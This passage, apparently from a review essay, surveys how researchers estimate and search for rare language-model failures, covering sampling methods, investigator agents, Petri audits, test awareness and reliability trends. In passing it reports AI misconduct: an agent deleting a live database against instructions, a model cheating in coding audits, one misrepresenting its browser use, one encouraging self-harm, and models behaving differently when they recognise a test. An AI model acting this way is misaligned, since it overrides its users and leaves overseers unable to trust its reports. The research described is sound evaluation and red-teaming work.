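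The saving grew when Kim and colleagues took more answers per question. For Qwen on the fish problem, it rose from 3.7-fold with four answers to 16.4-fold with sixteen. Taking the most common answer removes one-off mistakes and leaves the questions that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to find by searching. The method is therefore well suited to failures that depend on the prompt, but much less suited to random errors that could occur in any reply.

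On the fish problem, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen, where a failure means that the majority vote of sixteen answers to a question was wrong. Single answers would presumably be wrong more often. All three models are more than 99.9% accurate by this measure, yet Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. An ordinary test would probably not show this difference. If those two models were tested on 1,000 versions of the problem, there would be a 42% chance that both scored 100%.

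Some pairings produced no failures in a million draws. Kim and colleagues put the upper limit on these pairings' failure rate at about 5 in a million, using a stricter, 99% version of the 3/n calculation. But to save computing, they drew repeatedly from a store of 16 to 40 answers per question. If a question goes wrong only once in 1,000 attempts, its store probably contains no wrong answer for repeated draws to find. A million such draws are therefore weaker evidence than a million fresh answers.

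### When all the rarity comes from the prompt

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the general form of this problem. They start with a stated distribution of inputs D, a model M that always gives the same output for the same input, and a yes-or-no property C of outputs. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for an input x drawn from D,

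when this probability is too small for plain sampling. If it is well below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will nearly always contain no failures, whether the true value is one in ten billion or one in a hundred billion billion.

Their experiments used three very small models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a chosen token was the model's top prediction for the next token. They built eight artificial distributions of inputs, such as hexadecimal strings or fragments of Python code. Each token was independent of the others, so even the "English" inputs were strings of unconnected words. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to get reference values, and picked up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. At a probability of one in a billion,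 the 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, so the lowest reference values are also rough.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling over inputs. One sampled tokens more often if they tended to raise the model's score for the target token. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score.

The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary inputs and did not need to find one that produced the target. The simpler method measured how far the target token's score fell below the top score, fitted a normal curve to these gaps, and used the curve to calculate how often the gap would close. The more elaborate method used the list of numbers from which the model computes its final scores. Wu and Hilton split each list into two parts, one of which had a particularly strong effect on the target token,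 and combined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,000 real lists into over four billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the target. The calculation is only right if the two parts vary independently.

The score for an estimate is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. On the four-layer model, always giving the same well-chosen number scored 2.62 on average. The normal curve did only slightly better, at 2.48. The recombination method scored 2.16, and the two forms of importance sampling scored 1.92 and 1.48.

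A weakness of this ranking is that it relies on an adjustment that a tester measuring a real failure couldn't make. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula with constants fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a tester wouldn't have. One effect was to replace each zero with a small positive number of about the right size.

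Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation even though it did worse, because a search for examples must sometimes fail. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody could find an input that produces a given code, but we can easily estimate the code's probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. But the accuracy of an extrapolation depends on its assumption about the part of the distribution that nobody has seen.

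Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the adjustment. They designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero:

loss = ∫ (t − true value) × (t + s)^(−α) dt,

where t runs from the true value to the estimate, s is a tiny constant and α sets the penalty for underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high, and a larger α makes underestimates cost more. With α = 2 and s = 0, it is the loss that Wu and Hilton used.

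They also added their own method, based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If an event requires passing nine thresholds in turn, and one candidate in ten passes each, its probability is one in a billion, but each step is easy to measure. Here the candidates are the internal lists of numbers, and the thresholds are successively smaller gaps between the target token's score and the top score. At each stage the program discards the candidates that don't pass the threshold, copies the survivors, and changes the copies at random to vary the population. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survived each stage.

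To make the random changes, Parulekar and Liu fitted a fairly simple statistical distribution that describes which lists of numbers are likely. If real prompts produce a different distribution, the estimated failure rate will be inaccurate. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal inputs, to this mismatch.

The ranking now depended on the penalty. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the recombination method did better than multilevel splitting because its estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling over inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that errs on the high side may be preferable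 for a safety audit. Equal penalties seem more suitable for comparing how often people and models produce gibberish, since an overestimate would be just as misleading as an underestimate.

### From a small test to everyday use

Even with a good estimate for each test prompt, we don't know how often a model will fail when millions of people type new ones. Jones and colleagues addressed this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Because a few prompts can account for much of the risk, they looked at the highest failure probabilities in a small set of prompts and at how quickly prompts became rarer as the failure probability rose.

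Suppose that, out of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a failure probability above 1 in a million, 10 have one above 1 in 100,000, and one has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Each time the probability threshold rises tenfold, the number of prompts above it falls tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about once in 100 attempts. The pattern can't continue beyond ten million prompts, where the probability would reach 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, describes the shapes that the tail of a distribution can take, which gives some basis for extrapolating to larger numbers of prompts.

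Jones and colleagues reported that they could forecast undesired behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. Angell and colleagues point to a weakness in the inputs to these forecasts. Estimating each prompt's failure probability by sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, handwritten text as a proxy. A model can give a harmful answer in many other words, so the proxy might not rise and fall with the total probability of a harmful answer.

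Angell and colleagues replaced it with their own importance-sampling estimates. The share of test prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold then gives the chance that at least one of n new prompts will exceed it, by the same formula as for failures among n outputs. They estimated this share from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests, and their predictions of the worst cases among the other 70% were close.

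This test was easy, however, because nearly all of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests the researchers had already measured. Each original request had 25 rewrites, and the random split put some of them on each side. Keeping all the rewrites of a request on the same side would have better tested how the results apply to new requests. Real users will also ask about things that appear on neither side.

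To forecast or estimate a failure rate, a tester must first specify which prompts the rate covers. Importance sampling over prompts also requires the probability of each prompt. Wu and Hilton could calculate this only because they had built their distributions token by token. Nobody can calculate the probability that a Grok user will type "balls". A tester can instead sample from records of past conversations, but the resulting rate applies only to the people and period those records cover.

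The tester must also decide in advance what counts as a failure. A short program can detect a phrase that repeats until the length limit, and with enough samples the tester can estimate how often this happens as precisely as needed. But a tester who checked only for such repetition in Claude's replies in August 2025 would have missed the Thai greetings.

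## Finding rare failures that nobody specified in advance

Nobody at Anthropic had a reason to count Thai greetings in answers to English questions until they appeared. To find a failure like that, testers have to try many prompts or read many outputs without knowing exactly what they are looking for.

A single example proves that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how often users encounter it. Suppose a search turns up a kind of prompt that gets gibberish 10% of the time. If one request in 100 is of that kind, it causes gibberish once in 1,000 requests. If only one request in a million is of that kind, it causes gibberish once in ten million. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) acknowledges that her team's tools at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, find situations that trigger a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in real use.

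An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has no such failures. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a program that searched for a hidden goal researchers had trained into a model. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs. If a model has a 50% chance of containing a hidden goal, and a search with a 42% success rate finds nothing, the probability that the goal is there falls only to 37%.

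### Training a model to find strange replies

Some researchers automate the search by training one model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model, the target, behave in a chosen way. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B as the target in most experiments. They gave it ordinary prompts, recorded its replies, and trained the investigator to work backwards from each reply to the prompt. They then had the investigator write several prompts for each desired reply, and trained it further to favour the prompts that made the target more likely to give that reply.

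If probability is all that counts, the search tends to find useless prompts. Earlier methods often produced strings of gibberish, and this investigator learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the text it was supposed to elicit. Li and colleagues therefore maximise

average of ln p(y|x) + β₁ × variety − β₂ × unnaturalness,

where x is the prompt, y is the desired reply and p is the target's probability. Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high if it writes many different ones for the same reply. Unnaturalness is the average of −ln p(x), so a prompt that the target itself rates as very improbable text carries a large penalty. The two β values set how much each term counts.

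Investigators are trained in several rounds, with a penalty for prompts that resemble those of earlier rounds. To elicit the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", an investigator from a later round no longer used "repeat after me" and instead supplied the start of a quotation from J. K. Rowling.

Natural prompts matter for judging whether a model is human-like in ordinary use. If a tester types random characters and gets nonsense back, it is unclear what a person should have replied. A model that repeats nonsense on request is doing what a cooperative person would do. But natural prompts aren't necessarily common. The penalty keeps the investigator close to fluent text, and users will never type most fluent sentences.

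Li and colleagues also searched for behaviours described in words, with another model judging whether each reply fitted the description. The investigators succeeded more than 80% of the time, both at getting the target to make things up and at eliciting odd behaviours taken from a psychology manual. Those figures measure the investigators' skill, and the target could still fail very rarely in ordinary use. In this version the target used greedy decoding, so the search looked for prompts that reliably cause a failure and would miss gibberish that comes from unlucky sampling.

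Very rare behaviours are hard to train for. If a prompt triggers a failure once in a million replies, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain none, and the investigator gets the same reward as for a harmless prompt. Schwettmann's team solved this by drawing replies from a separate "proposal" model and calculating a lower limit on the target's tendency to fail, which they call the propensity bound. A bound of this kind follows from the identity behind importance sampling. If s(y) is a positive score for how badly reply y behaves, p is the target's distribution and q is the proposal model's, then

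ln(average of s(y) under p) ≥ average under q of [ln s(y) + ln p(y) − ln q(y)],

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side can rise when a prompt makes a bad reply a hundred times as probable, even if the reply is still far too rare to turn up in a sample from the target. The investigator can therefore improve its prompts long before it has caused a single failure. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, investigators trained in this way found previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In some cases, a model encouraged self-harm in reply to an ordinary-seeming prompt.

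In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. They found some of the prompts that trigger these behaviours by gradually altering prompts with the help of the model's internals, and others by generating and testing prompts in bulk. They then sampled many more replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appear in 1% of replies and others in nearly all, but these rates apply only to prompts that the search had selected.

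In an entry similar to the Thai greetings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about whether to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The reply is fluent and on topic, but it is inhuman because a person who understood the question would be very unlikely to answer in a different language.

Other entries are failures that a person could also produce. When a user asked about cleaning grout, a model called Inkling recommended baking soda and then suggested an "intimate session". This is unacceptable from a chatbot, but people also make unwelcome advances. Other entries describe models that deny being an AI or claim to have a body, as a person would. The 1,300 patterns are ways to be a bad assistant, so somebody would have to sort them again to learn how many are inhuman.

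### Petri and the problem of recognisable tests

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool that guides its investigator with instructions instead of training it. A researcher briefly describes a scenario, and a model called the auditor acts it out with the target over many turns, inventing the user's messages and any files or tools. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including a catch-all for anything concerning.

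Anthropic used Petri to run 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 scores for each target. Anthropic cautions that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many scenarios don't try to produce the behaviour being scored. Petri can find behaviour that nobody had named, but only in the situations people think to test. Those situations mostly test for behaviour such as deception and sabotage, so they are a poor sample of ordinary chatbot requests, such as those for letters and recipes.

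Early versions of the auditor used leading questions and obviously artificial scenes, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks the auditor's planned action and requests a rewrite if it seems implausible. Together with more realistic scenario descriptions, this reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, it also made the opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some target models missed them, so a lower score could mean that the model did not notice the opportunity.

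A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism directly in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They showed a judge model one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly in 4.6% of pairs for Petri's audits of programming tasks, and in 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated at a similar rate in both conditions, but with only 50 audits in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

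Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it runs the target model inside the software that surrounds the model in the real product. The target gets its usual system prompt and real tools, and the auditor can only talk to it as a user would. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

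Whether the model recognises a test probably matters less for gibberish, because a faulty server or unlucky sampling scrambles replies either way. The bigger problem is that artificial prompts may trigger different failures than ordinary prompts do. Real conversations can also look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests from real users, about 1% of the responses mentioned that the request might be part of an evaluation. Few people who received a shocking request would wonder whether it was a test.

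### Letting a model run a business

An early mistake has little time to compound in a single reply. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Each step is easy, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens.

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned its initial $500 into an average net worth of about $2,218. The one person who tried the task ended with $844. But Claude's worst run finished at $476 without selling anything. In one failed run, the model assumed that an order had arrived before it had, couldn't restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

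Getting a delivery date wrong is an ordinary human mistake, but everything the model did next seems inhuman. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory for recent text filling up, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain them. But because the experiment included only one human attempt, it can't show how often people would ruin the business.

A second edition, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and ranks models by their average final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. A higher average is good evidence of greater ability but weak evidence about rare collapses. If a model collapses in one run in 20, there is a 77% chance that five runs will include no collapse.

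### Failures that come from the scoring

Rewording the questions in an ordinary benchmark can also expose failures, if the scoring program can read the replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested 15 small open models on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt and 500 examples per combination. On a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, the five main models averaged 79.6% across four versions of the prompt. On the fifth, which asked them to reason before answering, they averaged 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

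The apparent collapse came from the scoring program, which read only the first character of each reply. A reply that begins with reasoning starts with a word like "Let" or "Looking" rather than an answer letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee repaired the scores in two ways without changing the models' written reasoning. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and letting the model choose only among the letters recovered 102.7%, more than was lost, perhaps because the reasoning helped.

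Some of the false failures contained inhuman behaviour. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the phrase search recovered only 76.4% of the loss, because some replies repeated themselves until the 256-token limit. Asking the model for a letter after its reasoning recovered 99.9%. The model could evidently still choose the right answer after getting stuck in a loop, so scoring only the letters would have hidden the loops.

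A strange score can be a clue that something similar has happened elsewhere. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, one DeepSeek model's accuracy differed by 91.6 percentage points between its best and worst prompts. Its worst score was therefore at most 8.4%, while guessing would give 50%. A model that merely found the task difficult would score much higher than that, so it is more likely that the replies didn't contain an answer where the program looked for one. Reading the full text is the only way to tell whether those replies were sensible reasoning or gibberish.

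In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) record how each output ended, how long it was and whether it contained an answer before they check whether the answer is correct. They gave 150 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, to three Qwen models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Of the 450 outputs, 49 (10.9%) reached the limit without a final answer. Two DeepSeek models did this in 5 of 300 outputs. None of the five models did it on the study's science questions.

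These 49 outputs aren't necessarily inhuman, because a long, sound derivation can stop at the token limit just as an endless loop does. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, all five unfinished outputs reached an answer, and three of the answers were correct. They didn't repeat the mathematics test on Qwen with the higher limit, and they hadn't kept the complete replies from its first run, so the number of loops among the 49 is unknown.

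### Reading real conversations

People discover some failures only when they use a system. *Toward a public science of model behavior* reports that in July 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a start-up's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Real conversations have an advantage over tests because they contain the requests people actually make, and because a random sample of them gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

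However, developers can't read everything. In its postmortem of the August 2025 faults, Anthropic said its privacy controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially unreported ones. This protects users but made the faults harder to investigate. Anthropic said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve real users, which should catch some server faults without anyone reading private messages.

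OpenAI described another method in December 2025. Its researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the final reply, and had a new model write a new one. This lets them study a model's behaviour on realistic requests before releasing it. With GPT-5.1, they found a failure they hadn't known to look for, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The method works less well for long tasks, because the new model continues a conversation from an older model and so cannot make its own early mistakes.

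### When most flags are false

Nobody can read a million conversations, so developers need an automatic judge to pick out the suspicious ones. If failures are rare, even a very accurate judge will mostly flag good outputs. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is a failure, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other outputs. In a million outputs, it would flag all 100 failures and about 1,000 good outputs, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would estimate the failure rate at about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

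A second judge can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that the second judge also catches every failure and looks only at the outputs the first one flagged.

| Judges applied to 1 million outputs | True failures flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Second judge repeats 90% of the first one's mistakes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
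| Second judge repeats half of them | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| Second judge's mistakes are independent | 100 | 1 | 99% |

Language models trained on similar text may well share many of their mistakes. Yang and Hou used three judge models to re-examine mathematics answers, and all three gave the same label to 90.5% of the items. The researchers do not treat this agreement as proof of correctness, because the models' errors may be correlated.

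People can review the flags instead. At a minute each, the 1,100 flags would take about 18 hours, compared with nearly two years of non-stop reading for the full million outputs. But this review only removes false alarms and doesn't find failures the judge missed. If the judge missed half of the 100 failures, those 50 would be scattered among nearly a million unflagged outputs, and someone who read 1,000 of these outputs would have about a 5% chance of seeing a failure.

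Checking only some of the outputs can also distort a comparison between models. In Yang and Hou's study, a simple scoring program put Qwen 7.9 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek on the mathematics problems. After the three judges re-examined some of the answers the program had marked wrong, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But they had re-examined 70 of DeepSeek's answers and only 24 of Qwen's, so DeepSeek had more chances to gain.

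Searching for failures makes false flags more common, because a search that rewards whatever the judge flags will also find the judge's mistakes. An early judge for *WeirdChat* counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label transcripts from the search, revised the judge's instructions wherever its labels differed from the human ones, and repeated this until the two consistently matched.

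Testing the judge on outputs with known labels is useful but requires many such outputs. Yang and Hou's judges labelled all 100 of their test items correctly, including 50 that were correct answers. By the 3/n rule, a judge that makes no mistakes on 50 good outputs could still wrongly flag up to 6% of good outputs in general. At that rate, a million ordinary outputs would produce about 60,000 false flags alongside the 100 real failures.

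## Whether rare failures decline as models improve

Estimates and searches like these each apply to a single model, and developers keep replacing their models with better ones. If inhuman outputs disappear as models improve, much of the dispute about humanlikeness is temporary.

Suppose an old model gets 20% of its answers wrong and produces gibberish once in 10,000 outputs. A new model gets 2% wrong, a tenth as many. The gibberish rate could have fallen just as far, less far, or not at all.

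| Model | Wrong answers | Gibberish | Share of wrong answers that are gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| New model, gibberish falls in proportion | 2% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| New model, gibberish falls more slowly | 2% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 |
| New model, gibberish doesn't fall | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |

If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per reply but produces half as much gibberish, any given mistake is five times as likely to be gibberish. Rare failures can therefore decline while the remaining mistakes become less human. If gibberish also fell tenfold, the daily number of gibberish replies would still stay the same if people used the new model ten times as much. Bursts of gibberish from faulty servers may not decline at all, because they don't depend on how able the model is.

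### A bet on disappearing mistakes

The best-known argument about this began when the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, retested some of Marcus's published examples of model failures. GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". A newer version of GPT-3 wrote "Greek", and by Alexander's count it got five to seven of nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly he marked them. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and gave the newer version four and a half points. In its continuations, a person who mixed grape juice into cranberry juice no longer died, but a lawyer still wore a bathing suit to court. Alexander expected newer models to fix most of each new batch of failures within a year or two. He added that this wouldn't prove Marcus wrong about what the models lacked.

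In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that developers had fixed some examples but not the general problem. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he thought the models still had no causal model of the world, and he offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. He conceded that there might be fewer "absolute howlers per attempt". Alexander declined and proposed other bets. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accepted two of them, about whether general intelligence would require a fundamentally new approach. He gave existing designs less than a 20% chance of reaching general intelligence with reliable reasoning through scaling alone.

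Alexander had retested only failures, which makes a model look better even if nothing has changed. If a model gets each prompt right half the time at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of six earlier failures right on a second attempt. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran all 80 of their examples. The success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50%, and the failure rate fell from 45% to 40%. With so few tests, a change of five points could easily be due to chance. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but gave the answer five in 2022.

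Davis and Marcus also had the impression that the newer version was much less likely to give ridiculous answers or wander off the subject, but they didn't count bizarre answers separately. If they were right, the mistakes were becoming less bizarre even though there were nearly as many of them.

Both predictions have held up fairly well. *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post correctly. Commenters objected that the examples were probably in the training data by then, although one reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Commenters also found new mistakes. When asked for the third letter of the third word of a sentence beginning "What is the third letter", GPT-4 took the third word to be "third" rather than "the". The person who posted this exchange admitted not noticing the error at first.

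In June 2022, Alexander also bet a reader $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions within three years. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that two leading generators still fell short in January 2024, but that ChatGPT 4o met the terms in 2025 by getting at least three of five fixed prompts right. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded that the terms had been met but disputed that models had mastered the general skill. He was still finding failures in GPT-5, such as the Canadian prime minister it listed as dying before he was born.

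The two predictions don't conflict, because a determined critic can still find failures in a model that fails far less often. Someone who tries 150 prompts will almost certainly find a failure if the model fails on 1 in 20, and has a 78% chance if it fails on 1 in 100. The useful figure is how many attempts it takes to find a failure, which Marcus's phrase "howlers per attempt" describes. Nobody can calculate this for the original GPT-3 tests, because Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts they dropped.

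### Errors on easy questions

When GPT-4 came out, Marcus complained that nobody could predict which problems it would get wrong. People usually expect mistakes on hard questions, not easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' errors fit this expectation.

Zhou and colleagues compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and an open project called BLOOM. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each question came in 15 natural wordings. They put all the questions on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail.

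All the models did worse on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty helps predict their errors. But the larger and more heavily trained models improved mostly on medium and hard questions. They could add numbers of 50 digits or more and still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty, after the researchers allowed for guessing on the science questions. The only exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

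Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from what they call avoidance, which includes refusals, evasions and text that isn't an answer. Base models, which have had only their initial training, often produced the last of these. After developers had trained models to follow instructions, avoidance fell sharply and plausible wrong answers became more common. The researchers count this as a loss of reliability, because people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as right. But the same training can make a model's failures more humanlike, since a person might give a confident wrong answer about a city but usually wouldn't respond with irrelevant text.

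These errors were far too common to belong to the tail, and the models are old. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use outside tools or elaborate reasoning. In a separate document, they collected dozens of similar failures from newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples show that newer models still fail in this way, but they give no rates to compare with the earlier ones. On some easy tasks, failure rates have clearly become low, though not zero. Kim and colleagues measured a few failures in 10,000 on arithmetic templates.

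### From 50% to 80% success, and beyond

Another way to study reliability is to measure how hard tasks can get before a model's success rate drops below a chosen level. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In May 2026, METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the task length by a factor of at least five. The 16-hour figure is a lower limit because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

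If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that the model finds some fairly short tasks hard for reasons other than their length.

An 80% success rate allows one failure in five, which is 2,000 times as many as a 99.99% success rate allows. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. Extending the curve through the two published figures gives a horizon of about four minutes at 99% success and about one second at 99.99%. These are not predictions, because nobody has tested the curve anywhere near that far out. The published figures therefore provide little information about very high success rates.

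If the curve kept its shape as models improved, each doubling of the horizon would nearly halve the rate of rare failures on a given short task. But if some unrelated cause, such as unlucky sampling, ruined one attempt in 10,000 whatever the task, it would hardly affect the 50% or 80% horizon. Both horizons could then keep growing for years while that failure rate stayed the same.

### Getting the same result twice

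In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether reliability has kept up with ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and 26 customer-service tasks from a second benchmark, τ-bench, with answer keys that another team had checked.

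Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, deliberately made tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were. Their reliability score was the average of consistency between runs, robustness to these changes, and how well stated confidence matched success. Over 24 months, this score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

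Some aspects of reliability changed faster than others. Models' confidence came to match their success rates more closely, and recent models broke rules less often. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Models also often failed when they repeated a task they had already completed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

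It would be a mistake to conclude that failures have hardly declined. For a task on which a model succeeds in a share p of its runs, the consistency score is

(2p − 1)².

A model that fails all five runs gets a perfect consistency score of 1, while a better model that fails only one of them gets 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to keep consistency separate from accuracy, since a user can plan around a tool that always fails at a given task. Because of that separation, a flat score doesn't show whether failures are becoming rarer.

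They acknowledge the objection that a separate measure of reliability would be redundant if models were capable enough. A model that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, and one with a 99% success rate on every task would have a consistency score of 0.96. But the results suggest that models can become much more accurate without getting close to perfect consistency.

The experiment is also too small to reliably detect very rare failures. Five runs of all 191 tasks come to 955 attempts, which have only about a 9% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. Rabanser and colleagues recognise a similar problem with breaches of safety rules, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. They exclude these breaches from the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

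### Errors that change from run to run

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may give the same one every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They used a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are pure scatter.

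The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and attitudes to AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led the models to reason for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

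As the Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance.

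Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, so its total error is 0.20 and its incoherence is 20%. A larger model has 0.03 of each, for a total error of 0.06 and an incoherence of 50%. The larger model's answers vary less than the small model's, but variance makes up more of its error. In the Qwen3 results on the hardest questions, bias and variance also both shrink as models get larger, with variance shrinking more slowly.

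"Incoherent" here describes a model whose answers to the same prompt vary between attempts. A model that chooses answer B on one run and C on the next is incoherent even if it writes a sensible paragraph both times, while a model that always responds with the same gibberish is coherent. Variation between attempts is not inhuman in itself. In a survey that Hägele and colleagues include, one group of people ranked various animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. These rankings are subjective, but they are a reason not to assume that erratic errors make a model less like a person.

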